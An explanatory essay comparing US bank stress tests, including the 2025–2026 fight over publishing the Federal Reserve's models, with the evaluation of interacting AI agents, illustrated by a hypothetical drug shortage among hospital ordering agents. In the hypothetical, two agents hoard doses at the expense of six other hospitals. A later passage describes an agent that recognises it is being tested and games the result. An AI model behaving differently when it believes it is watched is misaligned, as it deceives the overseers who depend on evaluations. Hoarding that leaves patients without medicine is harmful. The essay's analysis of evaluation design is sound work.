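# What the controversies over bank stress testing teach about evaluating multi-agent AI systems

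## How bank stress tests and multi-agent AI evaluations work

A bank stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a severe but plausible economic downturn. Regulators in the United States and Europe have run these tests regularly since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In the United States, the result helps determine how much of a large bank's funding must come from its shareholders.

Multi-agent AI evaluation is newer than bank stress testing. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders or running code. In a multi-agent evaluation, several agents act on one another or on a shared environment, and the evaluator measures the joint outcome.

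Bank stress tests and multi-agent AI evaluations both use an invented crisis to learn how the tested party would handle a real one. In both, the people running the test must decide how much the tested party may know beforehand. Bank regulators have argued over that decision for more than fifteen years, largely in public. The record of their debate is useful to people who design tests for AI agents, if they know which parts of the two practices match.

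### Why a bank needs capital

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, mainly deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called its capital. The bank lends out its capital along with the deposits rather than keeping it in a vault. When borrowers default, the bank still owes its depositors the full amount, so the loss comes out of capital first.

A hypothetical bank has $150 billion of assets, $138 billion of deposits and other debts, and $12 billion of capital. If it loses $5 billion, it still has $7 billion of capital, and its depositors are safe. But a loss of $13 billion would leave it unable to repay everyone, and depositors who suspect this would have a reason to withdraw their money before others do.

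Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. A US Treasury bond counts as zero, and an ordinary business loan counts at its full value. If the invented bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, its $12 billion of capital gives it a capital ratio of 12.0%. The ratio that matters most in US rules is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which counts only common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses most readily.

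### From scenario to capital requirement

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, starts each annual test with a scenario. In the severe scenario for 2026, unemployment climbs by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026, introduction). Unemployment also reached 10% in the 2025 scenario, but it started lower, so the rise was larger. In a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) explains that unemployment in the scenario must always peak at 10% or more. This rule is meant to make the shock larger in good times, when borrowers look safest.

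The test uses data that each bank reports to the Federal Reserve on its loans, securities and income, mostly through regular filings. The 2026 test covered 32 banks, and its projections started from their position at the end of 2025.

The supervisory models are the regulator's equations for turning a scenario and a bank's data into projected losses and revenue. The documents listed on the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page cover models for credit risk (borrowers who default), market risk (securities that lose value), operational risk (such as fraud and lawsuits) and revenue, as well as models that add up the results. A credit model might use the path of unemployment and the features of a bank's card loans to project the share of those loans that goes bad in each quarter. Banks also run the scenario through their own models, which gives supervisors some evidence of how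 well each bank understands its risks.

Leaving out some adjustments, the models then carry capital forward one quarter at a time:

capital at the end of a quarter = capital at the start + revenue − expenses − losses − taxes

The projection runs for nine quarters, and the test uses each bank's lowest ratio in that period because a bank that would fail in the fourth quarter would not be saved by a recovery in the ninth. In the 2026 test, the combined ratio for the 32 banks started at 12.8%, fell to 11.2% and recovered to 12.7%. Projected losses were nearly $708 billion, but the ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points because banks still earn revenue in a recession, and the models use it to offset losses.

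Since 2020 a formula has turned the projection into a requirement, the stress capital buffer:

buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + one year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, with a floor of 2.5%

In the scenario, the invented bank loses $7.0 billion and earns $4.4 billion after expenses (ignoring taxes), so its capital drops from $12.0 billion to $9.4 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stay at $100 billion, its capital ratio falls 2.6 points, from 12.0% to 9.4%. Planned dividends of $0.5 billion add 0.5 points, which brings the buffer to 3.1%.

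The dividend term equals the dividends planned for the fourth to seventh quarters divided by risk-weighted assets in the quarter when the capital ratio is lowest, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Stress Capital Buffer*.

The buffer is added to a minimum of 4.5% that applies to every large bank. The largest and most interconnected banks must add a surcharge of at least 1.0%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Without a surcharge, the invented bank needs 4.5 + 3.1 = 7.6%. If it holds exactly that much when the imagined recession arrives, the buffer covers its 2.6-point loss and 0.5 points of dividends, leaving it at the 4.5% minimum. A bank whose ratio drops below its full requirement faces automatic limits on payments to shareholders and on discretionary bonuses, as Funds Society reports.

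The floor limits a bank's incentive to improve its test result. Had the invented bank's ratio fallen only to 11.0%, the sum would be 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5%, and the floor would raise the buffer to 2.5%. Any further improvement in the result would gain the bank nothing. Above the floor, though, each tenth of a percentage point that its managers can cut from the projected fall lowers the requirement by $100 million, whether or not the bank has become safer.

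In the 2024 table of the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2024), the lender Ally has a buffer of 2.6% and a total requirement of 7.1%, while American Express has the minimum buffer and a total requirement of 7.0%. The same scenario can affect two banks very differently. In the 2026 test, Ally's ratio fell by 2.5 percentage points and American Express's by 0.8, according to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve had frozen buffers until 2027 while it revised its models, so these declines did not change any bank's buffer. Under rules it adopted in September 2026, the Federal Reserve will average results over two years, according to the same article.

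### The test of 2009

Bank stress testing began as an emergency measure. By early 2009 investors suspected that large US banks had heavy mortgage losses still to come, and the banks could not credibly show otherwise. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, writes in *Stress Testing During Times of War* (2020) that markets already had a fair idea which banks were short of capital but did not know how large the shortfalls were.

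The Treasury and the bank regulators chose the 19 institutions they considered most important to the financial system. They wrote a scenario that was worse than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. Supervisors checked the banks' data and assumptions and estimated losses for each kind of loan. On May 7, 2009, they published the results for each bank, a break with the custom of keeping supervision secret. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital within six months. Nine of them raised the money from private investors, according to Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time. Bank shares recovered, and the price of insurance against a bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

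Most policymakers and scholars consider the exercise a success, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, called it one of the turning points of the crisis. It is harder to determine how much the test contributed to the recovery. The Treasury had already deployed $294 billion, most of it into banks, and the government was guaranteeing much of what banks borrowed. The results were also better than people had feared, and good news calms markets more easily than bad news. Judge herself warns against reading too much into a single case.

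European authorities also published detailed results when they tested 91 banks in 20 countries in 2010, but markets hardly reacted. Several banks that had passed got into trouble later, which suggests that investors were right to be unimpressed. Investors evidently needed to believe that the test was hard, as well as to see detailed results.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 turned the emergency stress tests into a regular requirement. From 2011, the Federal Reserve could block a bank's planned payments to shareholders if either the bank's numbers or its planning fell short. The buffer formula replaced the Federal Reserve's judgment in 2020.

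### The same steps with AI agents

Methods for evaluating multi-agent systems are less settled than those for bank stress tests. Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, says in an episode of the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that most effort so far has gone into testing AI models by themselves, and that good practice for testing whole systems where they are used is less developed. A hypothetical example can still show the steps of a multi-agent evaluation.

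Suppose eight hospitals each plan to let an AI agent order a certain drug from the same wholesaler. Each hospital uses 100 doses a day and has 1,000 in stock. An evaluator wants to know how the eight agents together would handle a shortage.

In the scenario, a factory closure cuts the wholesaler's deliveries from 800 doses a day to 560 for 30 days. The scenario also has to specify which agents take part, including details such as whether all eight run on the same underlying model or whether one has instructions to stockpile.

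The evaluator then sets up the agents and their tools, and instructs each agent to keep its hospital supplied. Each agent can look up the stock, place orders, write to the other agents and call a human pharmacist. These permissions should match those the agents will have in real use. If the agents cannot write to each other during the test, it will not show whether they would arrange to share the drug or conspire against one another.

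The agents interact over 30 simulated days. Each day, every agent sees its stock and messages and places an order. A program playing the wholesaler fills the orders, updates the stocks and records what happened.

The eight hospitals need 24,000 doses over the month. Deliveries of 16,800 and stocks of 8,000 make 24,800, so there is enough for everyone. If two agents respond to the news by doubling their orders, and the wholesaler fills those orders in full, the other six hospitals share the remaining 160 doses a day. Their shelves are empty in about two weeks, and by the end of the month they have missed 7,200 doses, while the two that ordered double have 8,000 in store. If each agent were scored only on its own hospital, the two that caused the shortage would get full marks. The failure shows up only in a joint measure, such as doses missed across all eight hospitals.

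Finally, the hospitals decide how to act on the result. They might switch the agents on, cap the size of orders and test again, or have a pharmacist approve every order during a shortage. They have no formula, like the one for the stress capital buffer, for choosing a safeguard based on the 7,200 missed doses.

| Part of the test | US bank stress test | Multi-agent evaluation | How well they match |
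|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Paths of unemployment, prices and interest rates over nine quarters | A situation, a set of counterparts and a shock | Well |
| What the tester examines | A bank's balance sheet at a fixed date | Agents with their instructions, tools and permissions | Partly: a balance sheet takes no action during the test |
| From scenario to outcome | Supervisory models calculate losses and revenue | Agents act in a simulated environment | Poorly: a calculation against a live run |
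| Result | Lowest projected capital ratio, bank by bank | A joint outcome, such as doses missed | Partly: agents have no common unit like the capital ratio |
| Decision | A formula sets the buffer | Developer or user deploys, restricts or changes the system | Poorly: judgment takes the place of the formula |

The supervisory model has no true counterpart on the AI side. When the Federal Reserve tests a bank, the bank only supplies data, and equations represent its behaviour. In the hospital test, the agents' actions produce the result, so nobody has to write an equation that guesses how an agent would respond to a shortage. This removes one source of error, but the simulated wholesaler introduces another. If a real wholesaler would ration the drug evenly, the shortage in the example would never occur.

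### Judge's paper for Microsoft

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI began gathering experts from eight fields, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy, to ask what AI evaluators could learn from each. Judge wrote the chapter on banks in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. She ranks stress testing among the most important regulatory innovations from the 2008 crisis and concludes that its benefits and difficulties depend on the conditions in which regulators run the test.

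Judge's main evidence is again the 2009 test. Regulators could write a realistic scenario because the crisis was already under way and they could see what was hurting the banks. They could also be strict because Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Without such a backstop, she argues, regulators hesitate to run a public test at all, since a bad result could deepen the crisis they are trying to contain.

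The argument applies fairly directly to AI, though it rests mainly on one episode. An evaluator who finds a dangerous failure among widely used agents, but can't restrict or repair them, is like a bank regulator without the $700 billion and has the same reason to test gently or keep quiet.

Microsoft's summary of the project, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, draws a different lesson. It groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity, as fields where the thing under test depends on a complex and changing environment. In such fields, it says, testing may serve more to produce insight about risk than to trigger enforcement. This is a fair description of what banks learn from their internal tests, but it fits the US supervisory test less well. Ten banks had to raise capital in 2009, and since 2020 the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio has fed directly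 into a binding requirement. The banking case gives firmer support to the summary's observation that early design choices are hard to undo, as the decision to tie test results to capital requirements is still in dispute.

### Where the two differ

An evaluator can copy an AI system, run it through the same shortage 200 times, then change one detail and run it again, but nobody can do this with a bank. The Federal Reserve can rerun its equations, but that only repeats the calculation, including any mistakes in the equations.

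Reruns matter because agents built on language models often act differently even from the same starting point. If the hospitals run short in 12 of 200 runs, the estimated failure rate is 6%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3% to 10%. If they never run short in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. No bank regulator can attach such a frequency to a result. However, the figure applies only to that scenario and that version of the agents, and it does not measure how likely such a shortage is in the real world.

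Bank stress testers have more historical data to work from than evaluators of multi-agent AI. Recessions have come often enough, and lenders have kept good enough accounts, for a modeller to look up what happened to card loans the last time unemployment reached 10%. The Federal Reserve publishes historical data series alongside its scenarios. The eight hospitals have no such record, because no drug shortage has yet happened with these agents in charge. Most failures that evaluators of interacting agents worry about have no record either. Bank regulators can therefore use past data to judge whether a scenario is "severe but plausible", while AI evaluators mostly have to rely on their own judgment. Even a long record has gaps. Before the crisis of 2007–2009, as Judge recounts in her 2020 essay, regulators knew about many parts of the lending system that had grown up outside the banks. Nobody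 fully grasped how far that system was funding long-term loans with short-term money, or how exposed this left it.

Finally, a bank's managers know when they will be tested, and they receive the scenario. To improve the result, they have to change what the bank owns or owes, which costs money and shows up in its reports. An AI agent usually isn't told about a test and has to infer it from its surroundings. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. An agent that recognizes a test can change its result without any such expense, by ordering modestly for 30 simulated days.

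## The US dispute over publishing scenarios and models

Large US banks have long seen each year's scenario before the test runs, but until October 2025 they had never seen the full equations that turn the scenario into losses. The Federal Reserve withheld them because a bank with both could calculate its result in advance and rearrange its business to improve it. The banks objected that the result sets a legal requirement, and that a company should be able to read the rules it must follow. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's Board decided largely in the banks' favour.

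### Four kinds of disclosure

A regulator can publish the scenario, the supervisory models, the results, or the rules staff follow when they write each year's scenario, such as the rule that unemployment must peak at 10% or more.

A bank that knows only the scenario still has to guess how the regulator will translate a 30% fall in house prices into losses on its own mortgages. If it has only the models, it can calculate its losses in any recession but doesn't know which recession the test will use. Knowing how the regulator designs scenarios helps it narrow the range, perhaps years ahead. Even without the models, a bank can make a rough guess at the equations by comparing its published projected losses with its loans each year.

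In the hospital test, the scenario is the factory closure, and the closest thing to a model is the program that plays the wholesaler, together with the scoring rule. Under the design method, deliveries might always fall by 20% to 40%. A developer who knew that range could train its agents to behave well in mild shortages and never find out what they do when deliveries stop.

The date of publication matters as much as the content. The Federal Reserve used to release its scenarios in February, when it was too late for banks to change the year-end balance sheets being tested by selling loans that would do badly. For the 2026 test, it published draft scenarios on October 24, 2025, and tested balance sheets from December 31, which gave banks almost ten weeks to sell such loans. The final scenarios were "substantially similar" to the drafts, according to the February 4 release (Federal Reserve,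 2026). Supervisors can close this gap by using a balance-sheet date before the drafts come out.

| | Practice from 2019 | Practice under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Final version in February, after the balance-sheet date | Draft for public comment every year, then a final version |
| Models | Descriptions and sample loss rates, without the full equations | Full documentation, with public comment on material changes every year |
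| Design method | Public framework with guides for a few variables | Public framework with guides for more variables |
| Results | Bank by bank, after the test | Bank by bank, with two years averaged in the buffer from 2028 |

### From partial disclosure to a lawsuit

In 2019 the Federal Reserve disclosed more about its models without publishing them in full. It released longer descriptions of the loan models and their main variables, the loss rates the models produced for groups of similar loans, and projected losses on hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could see roughly how the credit card model treated borrowers with weak credit scores, but it couldn't run its own loans through the equations. The Federal Reserve said full disclosure might let banks improve their results without reducing their risks. It also worried that large banks would crowd into the same assets, or copy its models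 instead of building their own.

A year later, the stress capital buffer tied the models' output directly to a capital requirement. The banks base their legal case on that change. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency generally has to publish a draft of a binding rule, invite comments and respond to them before issuing it. The banks argue that an equation that sets a binding requirement is such a rule, whatever the agency calls it.

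The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion for Summary Judgment* traces the grievance to 2019, when commenters told the Federal Reserve Board that its approach was inconsistent with the Act, and the Board declined to release more about the scenarios and models or to take comments on them. On December 24, 2024, the Chamber, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and two Ohio associations sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio.

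The Federal Reserve had conceded much of this a day before the suit. On December 23 it announced that it would seek comment on significant changes to the test, citing an "evolving legal landscape". Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which made the old practice riskier to defend. The prospect of a suit may also have prompted the announcement.

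### The proposals of 2025 and the frozen buffers

The first proposal, in April 2025, addressed volatility but did not change the models. It would have averaged each bank's results over two years, beginning with the 2024 and 2025 tests. The Federal Reserve also wanted to move the date new buffers take effect from October 1 to January 1, to give banks an extra quarter to comply.

The larger package followed on October 24. In a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to publish the models for comment, along with amendments to the scenario framework and to its general policy on stress testing, and the draft scenarios for 2026. The new framework contained guides (stated rules for how a variable should move) for more variables than before. The Board approved the package six to one, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory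 stress test models* reported. Governor Christopher Waller voted for it and Barr voted against.

The Board had planned to use the revised models in the 2026 test, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). But the documentation was long, and in November the Board extended the comment period to February 21, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test therefore used the June 2025 methodology while the public studied the new models.

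This left the Board with results from models it was about to replace. On February 4 it voted to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr dissented. *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) says that he had opposed the comment process because it would make the tests stagnate, and that this was already happening. The frozen buffers come from the 2025 test, which used balance sheets from the end of 2024, so a bank that has taken on much more risk since then still has the same buffer.

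### What the final rules require

On September 30, 2026, the Board adopted two final rules, again by six votes to one, with Barr against. The first requires it to seek public comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. The same rule updates the scenario framework, finalizes the models for the 2027 test and changes the test's schedule, according to *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's account of the Federal Reserve's release. The 2025 proposal had set October 15 as the yearly deadline for publishing draft scenarios.

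That rule also changes the global market shock, a set of sudden price movements that the Federal Reserve applies to banks with large trading portfolios. These banks will now face two such shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. For example, interest rates might jump in one shock and plunge in the other. If a bank loses $1.2 billion on its trades in the first and $1.8 billion in the second, the $1.8 billion counts. Another bank might lose more in the first shock, so its result would depend on that one.

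Because each bank gets the worse of two outcomes, the change makes the test somewhat harsher than a single shock of similar size would. Preparing for the test also becomes more expensive, because a bank that has bought protection against a rise in interest rates can still lose heavily when they fall. A bank that knows both shocks in advance has to pay for protection against each.

The second rule introduces the averaging. For a bank that took part in the last two tests, the buffer formula will use

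projected fall = (this year's fall + last year's fall) ÷ 2

and add dividends as before. Suppose that the invented bank of the previous section has projected falls of 2.6, 2.6, 3.6 and 2.6 percentage points in four successive tests, with dividends at 0.5 points throughout. Without averaging, its buffer would be 3.1% in the second year, 4.1% in the third and 3.1% again in the fourth. With averaging it is 3.1%, then 3.6%, then 3.6%. The bank avoids the sudden jump, but it carries half of the bad year with it for an extra year.

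The Federal Reserve expects its changes as a whole to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, with no material effect on their overall level. That figure is plausible because the new formula averages two years' results. Under the old formula, the yearly change is this year's fall minus last year's. Under the new one, it is half the difference between this year's fall and the fall two years ago. If each year's result varied independently of the others, the typical change would be exactly half as large. Real results are not independent, and the requirement for a bank at the 2.5% floor already varies little, so averaging won't halve the changes for every bank.

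The smoothing also delays the response to real changes in risk. If the invented bank's projected fall grows by one point because its managers have bought riskier loans, its requirement rises by $500 million in the first year instead of $1 billion. Averaging does not remove the reward for gaming either. A trick that improves one year's result by 0.2 points lowers the buffer by 0.1 points for two years in a row.

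Averaging begins in 2028 so that it uses only models on which the public has commented. The first average will therefore combine the results of the 2027 and 2028 tests. The final rules otherwise follow the 2025 proposals closely, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### The case for disclosure

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for disclosure on due process grounds. In the statement quoted in Reg Report's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025), she said that banks should face clearly stated rules and that regulators should not shield capital requirements from public scrutiny. Her argument is about fairness, so it would hold even if disclosure made the test a little less accurate. The invented bank must hold another $100 million of capital for every tenth of a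 point in the buffer, and under the old system it could not check the calculation. Barr would prefer to stop tying capital requirements to the test, which would also weaken the legal objection.

A second benefit is that outsiders can find mistakes. A statement that the Federal Reserve (2025) published in support of the October proposals said public feedback would help the Board improve its models and scenarios. A bank with an unusual business is well placed to notice when an equation built on industry averages is inaccurate for it. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. On the day it adopted the rules, the Board asked for further comments on a better model of noninterest income, such as fees, because banks earn it in very different ways.

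AI developers can reasonably make the same argument. If the simulated wholesaler in the hospital test behaves unlike a real one, the developer of the agents may be the first to notice. But an evaluator can show the developer the wholesaler program after the test, correct it, and rerun the test. The Federal Reserve can do this less easily, because it has one set of models and reuses most of it the next year.

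Disclosure does less to address volatility, another of the banks' complaints. The April 2025 proposal would have averaged results without revealing any equation, so a regulator could have had most of the smoothing while keeping the models secret. Disclosure instead makes requirements more predictable, because a bank that can calculate its requirement won't be surprised even when it changes a good deal from year to year. The bank associations want more predictability than they have received. SIFMA, the securities industry's association, asks the Federal Reserve in *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions* to explain how its design guides lead to the final path of each variable, and warns that results may otherwise stay volatile.

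Predictability matters to banks because they hold capital above their requirement in case of an unwelcome result. If the invented bank needs 7.6% and holds 8.6%, it has $1 billion in reserve for surprises. If it could forecast its requirement to within 0.2 points, it might keep $200 million and use the other $800 million for loans or payments to shareholders. Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, said in remarks carried by Global Finance that the revised framework, along with changes to other capital rules, would let banks plan capital more efficiently and support more lending. In their joint statement in the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*, the associations likewise expect a transparent test to lead to a more rational allocation of capital.

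Barr predicts the same reduction in spare capital but considers it a drawback. In a real crisis, the $800 million would have absorbed losses, whatever the bank's reason for holding it. The dispute here is over whether the extra capital was waste or protection. Someone who thinks the formal requirement is already high enough will side with Baer.

### Barr's case against

Barr set out ten objections in October 2025, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. The best known is that banks will game the published models. He expects them to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer for the test date, and buy hedges they could not keep in a real crisis.

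The first of these requires no deception. Suppose a bank can put $10 billion into either of two kinds of loan. Its analysts expect the first kind to lose 6% in a severe recession, and the supervisory model projects the same loss. They expect the second kind to lose 8%, but the model projects only 5%. Moving the money from the first kind to the second raises the bank's own estimate of its loss by $200 million and lowers the model's projection by $100 million. The loans are lawful and accurately reported. The bank only needs to know where the model is wrong, which is much easier to find out when the equations are published.

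Supporters of disclosure answer that the test is not the regulator's only source of information. In remarks quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, a supervisor says that regular examinations can guard against the danger. Examiners would watch how banks' portfolios change and make sure that banks hold enough capital for their risks. That could work, since a move of $10 billion into one kind of loan is hard to hide. But it would revive part of the banks' complaint, because an examiner who uses her own judgment to ask for more capital is less predictable than a secret equation that treats every bank alike.

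Barr also expects public comments to push capital requirements down. Banks have good reason to point out where a model is too harsh, but no reason to point out where it is too lenient. For example, a model might have ten errors, each worth 0.1 points of capital, with five too harsh and five too lenient, so that they cancel out. If commenters get only the five harsh ones corrected, the model has half as many errors but now understates the fall in capital by half a point. Staff would have had no good reason to refuse any of the corrections, because each was justified.

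Commenters with the opposite interest, or none, would remedy this, but it isn't clear that enough of them will take part. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports that the Board received five comments and describes them as representing a range of views. The scenarios changed little after this one round of comments, so the one-way pressure has yet to show up there. Barr complained that the draft scenarios were at the mild end of past tests before anyone had commented.

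Another objection is that the models will stop changing. Banks invent new products, so a model that is accurate today will miss some later risks. Under the new rules, staff who find that the models handle a fast-growing kind of loan badly must write up a material change, publish it and answer public comments before using it. Barr doubts that the Federal Reserve has enough staff to do this on schedule every year. The design guides add to the rigidity, since a scenario confined to stated ranges is less able to test for an unusual risk. The freeze on buffers in 2026 partly supports his view, but it happened during a transition in which the Board put all its models out for comment at once. The tests from 2027 onward will be better evidence.

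Barr's remaining complaint is that the Board released the full details of its models while it was still asking whether it should. If the comments had shown that disclosure did more harm than good, the Board could not have taken the details back, and they would have stayed useful to banks until the models changed materially. It might have published one model first, such as the one for card loans, and watched how banks' card lending changed. Evaluators of AI agents face a similar problem, because a published scenario can end up in the training data of later AI models. But they can at least write a new drug-shortage scenario far more easily than the Federal Reserve can rebuild its model of mortgage losses.

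### The $115 billion and the revenue model

The Board both published and revised its models. Barr reports that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by roughly one percentage point, or about $115 billion of capital across the tested banks. Higher projected ratios lead to lower required buffers.

Among the changes he lists, losses from events such as fraud and lawsuits no longer depend on how bad the economy gets in the scenario. The market model assumes that banks can adjust their positions sooner, which weakens the effect of the market shock. The mortgage model leaves out regional variation in losses, which can lower the estimated loss because losses grow faster than house prices fall. Suppose that lenders lose 1% when prices fall by 15%, 3% when they fall by 30%, and 9% when they fall by 45%. If prices fall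 by 15% in half the country and 45% in the other half, the average fall is 30%, but the average loss is 5%, compared with 3% if prices fall by 30% everywhere.

The Board answers that changes to the revenue model largely offset the lower losses. If the new models cut the invented bank's losses from $7.0 billion to $6.0 billion and its earnings from $4.4 billion to $3.4 billion, its capital still falls by $2.6 billion.

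Barr doubts that the offset will last. The revenue model relies on the banking industry's own estimates of noninterest income and expense, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. If the invented bank's projected earnings rose again by $0.5 billion, half the offset would be gone. The Board requested comments on the noninterest income model when it issued the final rules, so part of the revenue side was still under revision.

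According to *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025), the Federal Reserve published the projected paths of the 2025 test under both the old and the proposed models in December 2025. Outsiders can use them to compare the totals, but the comparison cannot capture gaming because it uses balance sheets that the banks drew up before they had seen the equations. Barr says the Federal Reserve acknowledges in the proposal's economic analysis that gaming will increase, but does not estimate how far it will lower capital. On his figures, every tenth of a point that banks gained this way would be worth about $11.5 billion.

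### Practice in the EU and the UK

European supervisors give banks the method and the scenario in advance but have the banks do the first calculation. In the EU-wide test, which the European Banking Authority coordinates, banks project their losses with their own models under a common rulebook. For the 2025 test, the authority published the final rulebook in November 2024, the scenario in January 2025 and the results in August. The Bank of England published the scenario for its 2025 test in March, with guidance for the seven participating banks, and the results in December. In both systems supervisors check the banks' figures against their own models, without a yearly public comment process on those models like the new American one. European banks therefore have less reason than American banks to study the supervisor's equations and more reason to submit optimistic estimates, which is the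 weakness Barr sees in the new US revenue model. Supervisors also use the results to inform their decisions about capital instead of applying a fixed formula, so European banks have less ground to object that a secret model has become law.

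## When secrecy does harm: the formal argument

A bank that cannot predict its stress test may turn down loans that would benefit the economy. This harms borrowers as well as banks, so it matters even to someone with no sympathy for the banks' legal case. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) work out when this harm outweighs the danger that banks will game a test they can predict. They conclude that a regulator that can freely adjust the test's difficulty should keep its model secret rather than publish it in full, though revealing a little may be better still. If the regulator cannot adjust the difficulty, publishing the model may be better.

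### What the bank and the regulator know

The working-paper version by Leitner and Williams (2020) sets up a game between one bank and one regulator. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, such as a new kind of business loan. The bank knows exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, a value written ω. The regulator sees only a score, s, which represents the output of its supervisory model. Assets with a higher ω tend to get higher scores, but a score can be too high or too low.

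The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark and commits itself to revealing the score or keeping it secret.
2. The bank learns ω, and the regulator learns the score.
3. The regulator reveals the score or stays silent, as it promised.
4. The bank picks an asset.
5. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky asset passes if its score reaches the pass mark.

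| Outcome | Payoff to the bank | Payoff to society |
|---|---|---|
| Safe asset | 0 | 0 |
| Risky asset, passes | u(ω), never negative | v(ω), negative if ω is too low |
| Risky asset, fails | −c | 0 |

The bank gains from the risky asset whatever its crisis value ω, because other people bear part of the damage if the bank gets into trouble. Society gains only if ω is high enough. When a bank fails the test, the regulator makes it swap the risky asset for the safe one, so society's payoff is zero. The bank also suffers a loss c, which could be a fall in its share price or harm to its managers' reputations.

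If the bank thinks the risky asset will pass with probability p, it invests when

p × u(ω) − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0, which is the same as p ≥ c ÷ (u(ω) + c).

### A loan that earns 10 or costs 30

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loan earns the bank 10 if it passes and costs 30 if it fails. The bank breaks even when the chance of passing is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, so it lends only if it thinks the chance is higher than that.

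A bank that makes a good loan gains 10 if it passes the stress test and loses 30 if it fails. The bank puts its chance of passing at 60%, because it doesn't trust the regulator's model to classify the loan correctly. Lending would bring 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 on average, so the bank refuses. If the regulator lowers the pass mark and the chance rises to 80%, the average becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and the bank lends.

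A lower pass mark also makes bad loans more likely to pass, but not necessarily likely enough for the bank to make them. A bad loan usually gets a worse score, so its chance of passing might rise from 30% to 55%, which is still below the 75% the bank requires. The bank sorts good loans from bad ones using knowledge that the regulator lacks, and it does so because it is afraid of failing the test.

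Disclosure removes the fear because a bank that can see the score can search through 100 bad loans, find the 55 that pass and earn 10 on each without risk. Its knowledge of the loans' quality no longer affects its choice. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by Leitner and Williams for a general audience, compares a favourable score to a green light for investments that the bank knows are harmful.

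### Why an easier secret test beats a published one

Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely. The proof starts from the best pass mark for a published test. The regulator keeps that mark but hides the score, which makes the bank more cautious. If this makes society better off, the proof is finished. If it makes society worse off, the bank must be so cautious that it refuses good assets. The regulator can then lower the mark until the bank invests in every asset that benefits society and no others. These investments also pass more often than under the published test.

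An earlier version of the paper, by Leitner and Williams (2017), contains an example that makes it possible to put numbers on this. Crisis values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, society's payoff is ω − 0.5, and the bank's is ω + 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.5, an asset passes with probability 0.25 + 0.5ω, so even the best one fails a quarter of the time. If failing costs the bank 2, the example gives these results:

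| Policy | Pass mark | Assets the bank chooses | Society's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score, best pass mark | 0.50 | Any asset that passes | 0.042 |
| Secret score, same pass mark | 0.50 | ω of at least 0.74 | 0.067 |
| Secret score, easier test | 0.33 | ω of at least 0.50 | 0.102 |
| Secret score, best pass mark | 0.29 | ω of at least 0.43 | 0.104 |

A regulator who could see ω directly would achieve 0.125. Secrecy helps here even before the regulator changes the pass mark, although the bank then refuses every asset between 0.50 and 0.74, all of which society would like it to buy. Lowering the mark leads the bank to buy those assets. The best mark is even lower and lets through some mildly harmful assets, because the gain from passing more good assets slightly outweighs the harm.

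If the pass mark is fixed at 0.5, the result changes once failing costs the bank more than about 2.9. The bank then turns down so many good assets that publishing the score is better for society. At a cost of 4.5, it never buys the risky asset, and secrecy achieves nothing.

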